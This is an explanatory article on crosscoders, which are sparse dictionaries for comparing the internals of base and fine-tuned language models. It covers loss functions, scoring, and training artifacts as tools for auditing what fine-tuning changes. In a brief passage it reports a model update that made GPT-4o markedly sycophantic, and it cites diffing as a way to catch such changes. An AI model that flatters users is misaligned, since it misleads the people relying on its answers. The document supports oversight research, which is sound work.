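# Crosscoders and sparse-dictionary comparison of base and fine-tuned language models

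## Comparing two versions of a model from the inside

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find how they differ. Usually the two networks are one language model before and after further training, and the aim is a readable account of which concepts the model gained, lost, or began to use differently. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a kind of sparse dictionary, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into parts a person can try to name.

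A simpler way to compare two versions is to give both the same prompts and read the replies, but this finds only the differences that the prompts happen to bring out. Comparing the models' internals might reveal a change that no tester thought to look for, and this hope drew AI safety researchers to the subject.

### Base models, fine-tuning and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its developers first train it to do this on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained continues a prompt as if it were the start of a document. Given "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", it may produce a second question, as in a list of questions, or a forum reply, because both often follow such a sentence on the web.

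Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data or towards a narrower goal. The base model is the version before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned model is the version after it. Chat-tuning is fine-tuning that produces an assistant, or chat model, which can answer a question about sharpening a knife with advice about whetstones. Before a chat model receives the user's message, software adds template tokens, which are special markers that open and close the user's turn and then open the model's.

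Inside, the model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the running total after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention part, which moves information between tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a second part, which transforms the information at a single token. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this research, each activation holds 2,304 numbers. Halfway through the layers, the activation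 at "knife" represents more than the word itself. Attention has added information from "sharpen" and "kitchen", so the activation can now reflect that the text is about looking after a tool.

Two versions of one model have the same layers and vector size, so anyone with access to both can run the sentence through each and compare the activations at "knife". The result is two lists of 2,304 numbers that differ a little almost everywhere and that a reader can't interpret.

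### Neurons, features and latents

Early work hoped to interpret a model's activations one neuron at a time. A neuron would stand for blue if its activation were high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if increasing it shifted the model's output towards blue things. Some neurons do look like this, but many others respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity.

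The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Suppose a layer has only one number, $h$, to record both whether a text concerns cooking and whether it concerns law. Cooking adds 1 and law subtracts 1. Reading a positive value as cooking, a negative value as law and zero as neither gives the right answer unless the text concerns both. On a text about restaurant licensing, the two cancel and $h$ is zero, the same as for a text about neither. If each topic turns up independently with probability $p$, this failure has probability $p^2$, or one text in 10,000 when $p$ is 1%, so the arrangement works well as long as the concepts are rare. The same approach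 works for three concepts in a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart. A simple rule that discards negative readings recovers any one of them exactly when it appears on its own, but all three at equal strength sum to zero.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron will respond to both concepts, even though there are enough dimensions for each concept to have its own. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and some researchers dispute it. But it led to many new tools in about three years because it suggests what to look for. If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at any one token, it should be possible to find a set of directions that can rebuild any activation using only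 a few at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such a set. One half, the encoder, turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each entry $i$ of this dictionary is a latent. It has a strength $z_i$, which varies from token to token, and a direction $d_i$, which stays fixed; $b$ is a constant offset. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has numbers. In the classic version, training minimises

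$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\lambda$ sets the price of using latents. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps the sum short. For "knife" in the example sentence, the result might be 6.2 times a "kitchen tools" direction, plus 4.0 times a "how-to question" direction, plus 1.1 times a "blades and weapons" direction, with every other latent at zero. (The numbers are invented.) The names come afterwards. A person, or another language model, reads the passages on which a latent is strongest and proposes a description.

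A feature is a concept that the model represents, while a latent is a dictionary's attempt to capture one. The literature often blurs this distinction. For example, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the research note that introduced crosscoders, calls the dictionary's entries features. The distinction matters because an SAE can split one feature across several latents and still score well on the usual evaluations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values still scored close to fully trained ones on several of those evaluations. A latent with a tidy description is therefore some evidence of a feature in the model, but not very strong evidence.

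### Ways to measure and to intervene

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match, regardless of their lengths. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0, and vectors 120 degrees apart score −0.5. In model diffing, it helps to check whether a concept's direction changed during fine-tuning.

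Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs, or subtracting one, and observing the output. Barez and colleagues give the example of a refusal direction, which is the average activation on requests that a model refuses minus the average on matched requests that it accepts. Adding enough of this direction might make a chat model refuse to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Such a result is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because adding one direction can disturb several features at once.

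Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) take activations from the middle of a base model, feed them into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measure how far the output moves from the chat model's normal output. They then add selected latents to the base activations before patching. If adding a few latents closes most of that gap, those latents account for much of the difference between the two versions.

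"How far the output moves" needs a number, and the customary one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions over the next token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions match. Suppose the chat model begins its answer to the knife question with "To" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, and patching makes the split even. With the patched run as $P$, the divergence is about 0.51 in natural-log units. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.37, so the order matters.

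A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour. For example, they might fine-tune a model to recommend one fictional brand of knife whenever cooking comes up, then test whether a comparison method finds the brand. Nobody has a full list of what changed in an ordinary fine-tuned model, so it is very hard to count the changes a method misses.

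### Why the difference might be easier to read than the model

Nobody has fully worked out what happens inside a large language model. Minder and colleagues argue for the smaller task of studying what fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than pretraining, which gives the model its general knowledge and machinery, so the changes should be limited and might be small enough to understand. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers also arise in fine-tuning, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model markedly sycophantic. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that an internal comparison with the previous version could have flagged the problem before release. This is conjecture, since nobody describes having run that comparison, but people in the field have this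 kind of use in mind.

Lindsey and colleagues were encouraged by earlier work in which SAEs trained on a base model mostly carried over to its fine-tuned versions, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of the representation in place. Minder and colleagues list several studies pointing the same way but still call conclusive evidence elusive. The premise that fine-tuning uses less compute than pretraining is also weaker than it was. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base. Such heavy fine-tuning undercuts the argument that the difference is bound to be small, but it need not rule out crosscoders. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it would make their approach preferable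 to reusing a base model's SAE, because there would be more new concepts for a fresh dictionary to learn.

A change can also be important without involving any new concept. The 2026 paper *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reconstructs the difference between a base model and a "thinking" model, which is trained to reason at length before answering. It uses steering vectors to trigger reasoning behaviours in the base model and a classifier to determine when to apply each one. To the extent that this works, training mostly taught the model when to use reasoning behaviours it already had. An inventory of new concepts would miss this, so Barez and colleagues define model diffing to include differences in how two models use the features they share.

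### From software review to model review

A well-known line of work from 2017 onwards scored how similar two networks' representations were overall, but such a score reveals little about what has changed. Lindsey and colleagues trace model diffing proper to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that, to their knowledge, first described the problem in 2018 and mentioned it in an external write-up of its agenda. Chris Olah, a team member who later co-invented crosscoders, proposed model diffing as a safety strategy in a 2019 workshop talk in Iceland. In a 2021 research prompt for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he described the wider goal of reverse-engineering networks well enough for auditors to catch safety problems nobody had anticipated.

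Comparing model versions is modeled on how programmers review software updates. They run a "diff" tool, which shows the lines that differ from the last approved version, and review those instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic gives the example of a 50-line update to a program with a million lines. Similarly, an auditor who trusted the previous version of a model could look only at what is new.

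The analogy to a software diff explains why people want to compare models, but it describes the tools poorly. A diff shows every changed line and no others, in a language the reviewer already knows. Subtracting one model's parameters from the other's is equally exact, but the result is a very long list of tiny numbers. Sparse dictionaries give more readable results by estimating the differences, so they can include changes that never happened and miss changes that did. Anthropic also warns that a single comparison may surface thousands of candidate differences, only a small fraction of which may matter for safety, and presents its own tool as a way of screening.

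### Three questions for the evidence

A latent may appear to belong only to the fine-tuned model because of how the dictionary was trained, even though the base model has the feature too. Barez and colleagues advise treating every supposedly exclusive latent as a hypothesis that needs further checks.

A latent that appears only in the fine-tuned model does not necessarily drive its behaviour. Suppose a comparison finds a latent for "confessing previous faults" in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. Barez and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned model may not use this feature, and that the original may contain other representations that could steer it towards confessing. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim that are easy to confuse, from lowest to highest: (1) information about a concept is present in the activations; (2) a decoder can read it accurately; (3) the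 actual direction has been recovered; (4) the rebuilt activation can replace the original without changing what the model does; (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route; and (6) the whole account correctly predicts cases it was not built to fit. Evidence for one level does not necessarily support the next, and finding a readable latent falls well short of showing that it causes behaviour.

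Nothing on that six-level scale concerns values. A value change is a lasting change in what a model favours or pursues across many situations, as distinct from a change in knowledge, style or format. If a fine-tuned model answers the knife question in numbered steps, its format has changed. If it describes a sharpening method that was not in the base model's training data, its knowledge has changed. If it adds a warning about cut fingers, it may have picked up a habit of phrasing, or it may now favour caution over usefulness in general, and one latent that is active on one sentence is not enough evidence to tell which. Some of the field's hopes depend on telling such cases apart. *Model diffing*, an entry in a 2025 review of safety research, describes the aim as checking whether safety behaviours are robustly "internalized" or only patched on at the surface.

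## How a crosscoder builds one dictionary for two models

Training one SAE on a base model and another on its chat model gives two dictionaries whose entries aren't matched to each other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. Each latent has one activation strength per token, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model.

### From two activations to one code

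The procedure starts by running the same text through both models and recording, at every token, the activation at one chosen layer. An encoder then turns the two activations into one list of strengths:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + c_i\right)$$

The vectors $e_i^{\text{base}}$ and $e_i^{\text{chat}}$ and the offset $c_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because the two products are added, activations from either model can make a latent active. Some versions, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), average the products instead. This makes little difference, because the learned vectors can double in size to compensate.

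A decoder then rebuilds each activation from the same strengths, but with that model's own directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

A crosscoder thus treats a concept as the same in both models if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs. But if chat-tuning makes an old concept active on new kinds of text, one shared strength can't describe both models. Minder and colleagues say that one of their method's main limitations is that it cannot distinguish a concept the chat model has newly learned from an old one that is now active in different places.

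### The loss, and why it favours exclusive latents

The original training rule adds up the errors for the two models and charges for every active latent. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the two-model version, which training minimises on average over tokens:

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

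The last part is the L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's strength by the combined length of its two decoder vectors. If the penalty counted only the strengths, training could halve it by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder vector, without changing the rebuilt activations.

Take a dictionary with two latents and activations of only two numbers. On some token the strengths are 2 and 1. The first latent has direction (1, 0) in both models. The second has (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model. With the offsets at zero, the rebuilt activations are

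$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = 2(1,0)+1(0,0) = (2,0) \qquad\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = 2(1,0)+1(0,1) = (2,1)$$

and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $2(1+1)+1(0+1)=5$. If the true activations were (2.1, 0) and (2, 1.2), the squared errors would be 0.01 and 0.04. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the total loss would be 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately. An ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations would instead use the length of the concatenated directions, $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. In the example, this would lower the penalty from 5 to $2\sqrt2+1\approx 3.83$. The entire reduction comes from the shared latent, since the exclusive one contributes 1 either way.

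The choice matters most for a latent whose two directions already differ greatly in length. Suppose its chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. The separate sum is 1.1 and the joint length is about 1.005, so deleting the base direction reduces the first by 0.1 but the second by only about 0.005. With the separate sum, each unit of length adds the same penalty however short the direction already is, so training shrinks the base direction to zero unless it improves accuracy enough to offset the penalty. With the joint length, further shrinking reduces the penalty less and less as the direction gets shorter, so a small remnant can stay. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint version produced no exclusive latents.

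Whether a crosscoder yields exclusive latents depends partly on its sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty that adds the two models' decoder norms separately. They note that the joint version gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, and might be preferable where finding model-specific latents doesn't matter. The separate penalty makes exclusive latents easy to spot, but it can also remove a base direction that the base model does use, an artifact that the next section examines.

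The training objective can also favor shared latents. A latent that is equally long in both models adds twice as much to the sparsity penalty as an exclusive one, but it reduces the error in both models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, the net benefit is therefore about double that of an exclusive latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that shared concepts take up most of the latents when a dictionary has too few for everything the models represent, which they believe is always the case in practice.

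### BatchTopK

The second sparsity rule puts no price on size. BatchTopK gives the dictionary a budget of $k$ active latents per token on average. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it computes a score for every latent on every token,

$$v_i = z_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

keeps the $nk$ highest scores in the batch, and sets all other strengths to zero. Training then minimises the rebuilding errors alone, apart from a small extra term described below.

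In the example, the two latents score 4 and 1. Suppose the batch contains one other token, on which they score 0.9 and 0.6, and $k$ is 1. The rule keeps the two highest scores, 4 and 1, which both belong to the first token. The second token gets no latents, and the decoder rebuilds it from the offsets alone. Real batches hold thousands of tokens, so the rule can assign more latents to complicated tokens and fewer to simple ones.

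To keep a latent's activity on one sentence from depending on the other sentences in the batch after training, Minder and colleagues replace batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold. This threshold is the lowest selected score in each training batch, averaged over batches. The extra term in the loss is for dead latents, which are never selected and so never improve. It trains up to 512 of them to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, so that they can become active again.

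BatchTopK does not penalise a direction's length, so nothing pushes a useful base direction towards zero. It still favours shared latents, though. Minder and colleagues compare a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model with one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model only. BatchTopK selects the first because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the second matters more to the chat model. To remove this bias, they tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but did not increase the number that passed their checks for being truly specific to the chat model.

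### Scoring which model a latent belongs to

Once the dictionary is trained, the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors suggest where it belongs. A latent that helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations has no use for a base direction. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score from 0 to 1, but two formulas go by that name or something close to it:

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right) \qquad\qquad R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}$$

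Both formulas give 0 for a latent that exists only in the base model, 0.5 for equal norms and 1 for a latent that exists only in the chat model. They differ between those points. For example, with a chat norm of 1 and a base norm of 0.5, the first gives ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75 and the second gives 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67.

| Base norm, when the chat norm is 1 | Max formula, Δ | Sum formula, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
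| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both formulas are in current use. Minder and colleagues use the max formula, as does *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026). Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use the sum formula in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, as do Kassem and colleagues, who put the base norm in the numerator, so that 1 means base-only. Minder and colleagues attribute the max formula to the original crosscoder note, but Kassem and colleagues attribute the sum formula to the same note.

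Minder and colleagues count latents with values from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only. Latents in the gaps between these ranges belong to no group. A chat-only latent can have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. For a shared latent, the shorter vector must be at least four fifths as long as the other. A cut-off of 0.9 would be stricter with the sum formula, where a chat-only latent's base vector could be at most a ninth as long as its chat vector.

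Other groups use different cut-offs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive if its score is below 0.05 or above 0.95. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, use a wider shared band, from 0.3 to 0.7. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, estimate the boundaries from the scores by fitting a Gaussian mixture, which describes the scores as a few overlapping bell curves. Counts of "exclusive" latents from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both the formula and the cut-offs match.

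A hard cut-off also makes exclusivity look more clear-cut than it is. Jiralerspong and Bricken define a truly exclusive latent as one whose decoder vector in the other model is exactly zero, and say that standard crosscoders almost never produce one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) calls the score a heuristic, which seems right. Even a score of 0.5 isn't always neutral. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations had larger norms overall, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat model.

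### When a shared latent has two different directions

Two decoder vectors of equal length can still point in different directions, so the comparison also uses their cosine similarity. When it is close to 1, Lindsey and colleagues take the latent to represent the same concept and serve the same function in both models. When it is low or negative, they suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, though they had not investigated this in depth. Suppose a latent for "tool maintenance" is active on the same tokens in both models, but its two decoder vectors are at right angles. If the later layers have changed little, they will respond differently to the concept in its new direction.

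Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some support for this reading in a toy model. They generated the activations themselves, so they knew which underlying factors the two "models" shared. When they rotated the shared factors further apart, the similarities spread to lower values. This shows that a rotated concept can produce a low similarity, but two unrelated concepts that tend to occur on the same tokens might also end up in one latent. In real models, the low-similarity latents often responded to a single token in a specific context, so they may be narrower than "an old concept in a new role" suggests.

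The training method also affects these similarities. In Minder and colleagues' experiments on the same layer of the same Gemma 2 2B models, 90% of shared latents had a similarity above 0.9 with the L1 penalty, but only 61% did with BatchTopK. Their training also starts each latent with identical vectors for the two models, so every similarity begins at 1 and falls only if training turns the vectors in different directions. A low similarity is a reason to look at a latent more closely. Sinha and colleagues use the angle between the vectors descriptively in this way, to help sort shared latents into preserved, amplified, attenuated and redirected ones.

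### Choices made before training

Most crosscoders for model diffing are trained on activations from a middle layer, where researchers expect the richest representations. Minder and colleagues used layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, while Sinha and colleagues averaged activations over three neighbouring layers. A comparison at one layer can miss a change that is visible only at another.

The width of the dictionary varies far more. Kissane and colleagues used 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B, and Minder and colleagues used 73,728, or 32 for every number in the activation. Kassem and colleagues got similar results for their modified crosscoder with 5 latents per number and with 32. No width so far has captured all the variance in the activations, and changes in the unexplained part won't show up in any latent. The smaller Gemma crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance with 81 active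 latents per token on average, and the larger one explained about 88% with BatchTopK and a budget of 100.

The training text determines which concepts a crosscoder can learn. A common mix is half web text and half chat transcripts. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens in total, and Minder and colleagues used 100 million of each kind. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed the chat transcripts, leaving only pretraining text, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%. The first token of a text often has an activation with an unusually large norm, so Kissane and colleagues dropped it. Jiralerspong and Bricken left out any activation whose norm was more than twice the batch median, and they also rescaled the activations so that both models would contribute about equally to the loss.

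The chat template is the most awkward choice, because both models must process the same tokens and only one was trained on the template's markers. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model, so they labelled the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". They worried that this would hide chat features active mainly on the special markers. Minder and colleagues kept the template for Gemma, and suggest that its absence and the smaller dictionary could explain why the earlier crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents. For Llama models, whose base and chat versions represent some of the markers very differently, they replaced several markers with ordinary tokens such as line breaks and hash signs. Keeping the template lets the dictionary capture what the chat model does at the markers, but some of the difference it finds there may only reflect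 that the base model wasn't trained on them.

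## Why a latent can look specific to one model when it is not

A chat-only latent has a base decoder vector of length zero, or close to it. This can happen because the base model lacks the feature, but the L1 penalty can also cause it when the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues identified two such artifacts, which they called complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. Simple arithmetic on the loss can show both.

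### Complete shrinkage

Take a feature that both models represent in the same direction, so that one number describes it on each token. On two tokens, the latent has strengths 2 and 1. The chat model's activations are also 2 and 1, while the base model's are 1.2 and 0.6, so the base model has the feature at 60% of the chat model's strength. Hold the latent's strengths fixed and set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 2. If the chat decoder vector has length $c$, its part of the loss over the two tokens is

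$$(2-2c)^2+(1-c)^2+2(2+1)c = 5(1-c)^2+6c$$

The slope of this expression is $-10(1-c)+6$, which is zero at $c=0.4$. For a base decoder vector of length $b$, the corresponding part is

$$(1.2-2b)^2+(0.6-b)^2+2(2+1)b = 5(0.6-b)^2+6b$$

Here the slope is $-10(0.6-b)+6=10b$, which is positive for every base norm above zero, so the best base norm is zero. The latent then has a chat norm of 0.4 and a base norm of 0, which gives it a relative decoder norm of 1, the score of a perfect chat-only latent. Without the penalty, the best chat and base norms would be 1 and 0.6, and the relative decoder norm would be 0.7 under the max formula.

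The penalty subtracts the same amount from both lengths, $\lambda\sum z/(2\sum z^2)=0.6$ in this example, and stops at zero. If the base model had the feature at 80% strength, its decoder vector would have length 0.2, which is half the chat vector's 0.4 rather than four fifths of it. With half the penalty weight, the original example would give lengths of 0.7 and 0.3. The penalty can therefore shrink the base vector to zero when a feature is weaker in the base model, and a heavier penalty can do this to stronger features. Real training also adjusts the latent's strengths, which changes the point at which the base vector reaches zero but not the mechanism.

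A penalty on the joint length of the two vectors would shrink both by the same proportion. In the example, the norms would be about 0.49 for the chat vector and 0.29 for the base vector, so the base vector would still be 60% as long. This fits the earlier observation that a joint penalty produced no exclusive latents.

Shrinkage also occurs in ordinary SAEs, where it usually makes the reconstructed activation somewhat too small. In a crosscoder, it can change which model a latent appears to belong to.

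### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose a feature has strength $\alpha$ on some token and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared latent rebuilds both activations and adds $\alpha(1+1)=2\alpha$ to the L1 penalty. A pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, rebuilds the same activations and adds $\alpha(1+0)+\alpha(0+1)=2\alpha$. The penalty is the same, so it does not favor the shared latent. Anyone who inspects the pair will find one chat-only latent and one base-only latent, and may conclude that the models differ.

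BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it does distinguish the two solutions. The shared latent counts once toward the limit, and the pair counts twice. Using the shared latent therefore leaves room for another active latent, which can reduce the error further.

The choice of latents is less simple when chat-tuning changes where a concept is active. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on another 30. The most readable dictionary would use three latents, one for each group of tokens. But a chat-only latent active on 120 tokens and a base-only latent active on 130 are enough to reconstruct the concept in both models.

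| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | 100 × 2 + 20 + 30 = 250 | 120 + 130 = 250 |
| Active latents, summed over tokens | 100 + 20 + 30 = 150 | 120 + 130 = 250 |
| Dictionary entries used | 3 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is again the same for the two-latent and three-latent versions. The two-latent version leaves a dictionary entry free for another feature, which helps when entries are scarce, but its "chat-only" latent is actually chat-only on just a sixth of the tokens where it is active. BatchTopK favours the three-latent version, as long as the dictionary has room for the extra entry.

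Decoupling can be detected because the chat-only latent has a base-only twin with nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, and none in the BatchTopK version. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different text. For those pairs, the models may well differ in where they use a concept rather than in whether they have it.

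### Latent Scaling

The decoder norms come from the same training that creates the artifacts, so they can't reveal them. Minder and colleagues therefore built a separate test, Latent Scaling, which returns to the activations. It takes a latent's strengths and its chat direction, and finds the multiple $\beta$ of their product that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\left\|\beta\, z(t)\,d^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(t)\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_t z(t)\;d^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(t)}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_t z(t)^2}$$

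The sums run over tokens $t$. The fit is ordinary least squares with one unknown, so it needs no further training. The same formula with the chat activations gives $\beta^{\text{chat}}$, and the score is the ratio $\nu=\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$. A value near 0 suggests that the base model lacks the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

In the shrinkage example, the strengths are 2 and 1 and the chat direction has length 0.4:

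$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\frac{0.4\,(2\times1.2+1\times0.6)}{0.16\times5}=1.5\qquad\beta^{\text{chat}}=\frac{0.4\,(2\times2+1\times1)}{0.16\times5}=2.5\qquad\nu=0.6$$

The ratio recovers the 60% that the decoder norms did not show. Both multiples exceed 1 because the penalty shortened the chat vector as well as the base vector, and dividing one multiple by the other cancels that distortion. The ratio also helps when directions overlap. Because of superposition, even a truly chat-specific latent can correlate with other features of the base model, so $\beta^{\text{base}}$ alone is hard to judge.

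A high ratio shows that a latent isn't exclusive to one model, but not which artifact made it look exclusive. To identify the artifact, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on two parts of the activations. For the error ratio, they subtract what the other latents reconstruct and fit the latent to the remainder. If shrinkage erased the base direction, the base model's share of the feature is still in this remainder. For the reconstruction ratio, they fit the latent to the crosscoder's reconstructed activations. If other base latents represent the feature, as in decoupling, it will appear in this reconstruction.

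These are the values in the two worked examples, with the two ideal cases for comparison:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage, base feature at 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling into an identical pair | 0 | 1 |
| Feature absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Shared latent, equal in both models | 1 | 1 |

Real latents fall between these values. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. By this standard, most chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma were artifacts, but most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder were not. To check the ratios, they compared them with how much each scaled latent reduced the error in the two models, and found a strong correlation.

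Latent Scaling has two limitations. In a simplified case where a feature is either fully present or absent, Minder and colleagues show that $\beta$ equals the feature's size multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent is active. A ratio of 0.6 could therefore mean a feature at 60% strength on every token or at full strength on 60% of them. The method also measures only the chat model's direction. If the base model represented the same concept at right angles to that direction, the ratio would be zero and the latent would pass as chat-specific. Passing is therefore good evidence that the base model lacks this direction on these tokens, but weaker evidence that it lacks the concept.

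### Competition for dictionary space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Most of the exclusive latents, which should have been the useful output, were hard to interpret. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The researchers presented the work as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

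They looked for a cause in their toy model, where the true factors are known. One experiment had 450 factors, 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. Another experiment had 700 factors, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with only 1,024 latents. In that experiment, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, as in the real models.

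One proposed explanation is that latents compete for limited space in the dictionary, and a shared latent starts with about twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent can compensate by being active on more tokens. One way to do that is to merge several unrelated concepts, which makes the latent hard to interpret.

The toy experiments support this account but don't settle it, because the number of factors changed along with dictionary size, and even the smaller dictionary had more latents than there were factors to find. Scarcity also probably explains the direction of the gap better than its size. If each active token brings the same saving per model, an exclusive latent needs to be active twice as often to match a shared one, but the gap in the real models was about tenfold.

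The later paper *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, while those exclusive to the ordinary model were active less often. Competition for space would not by itself predict opposite results for the two models.

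### The unexplained symmetry

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found almost the same number of exclusive latents in both models. The interpretable ones were similar across the two models, and latents for chatbot behaviour appeared on both the base and fine-tuned sides. This is strange if exclusive latents record what fine-tuning added. The near-equal counts did not appear in the toy model, where the counts followed the true proportions of exclusive factors, or in the open replication on Gemma by Kissane and colleagues, where Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones.

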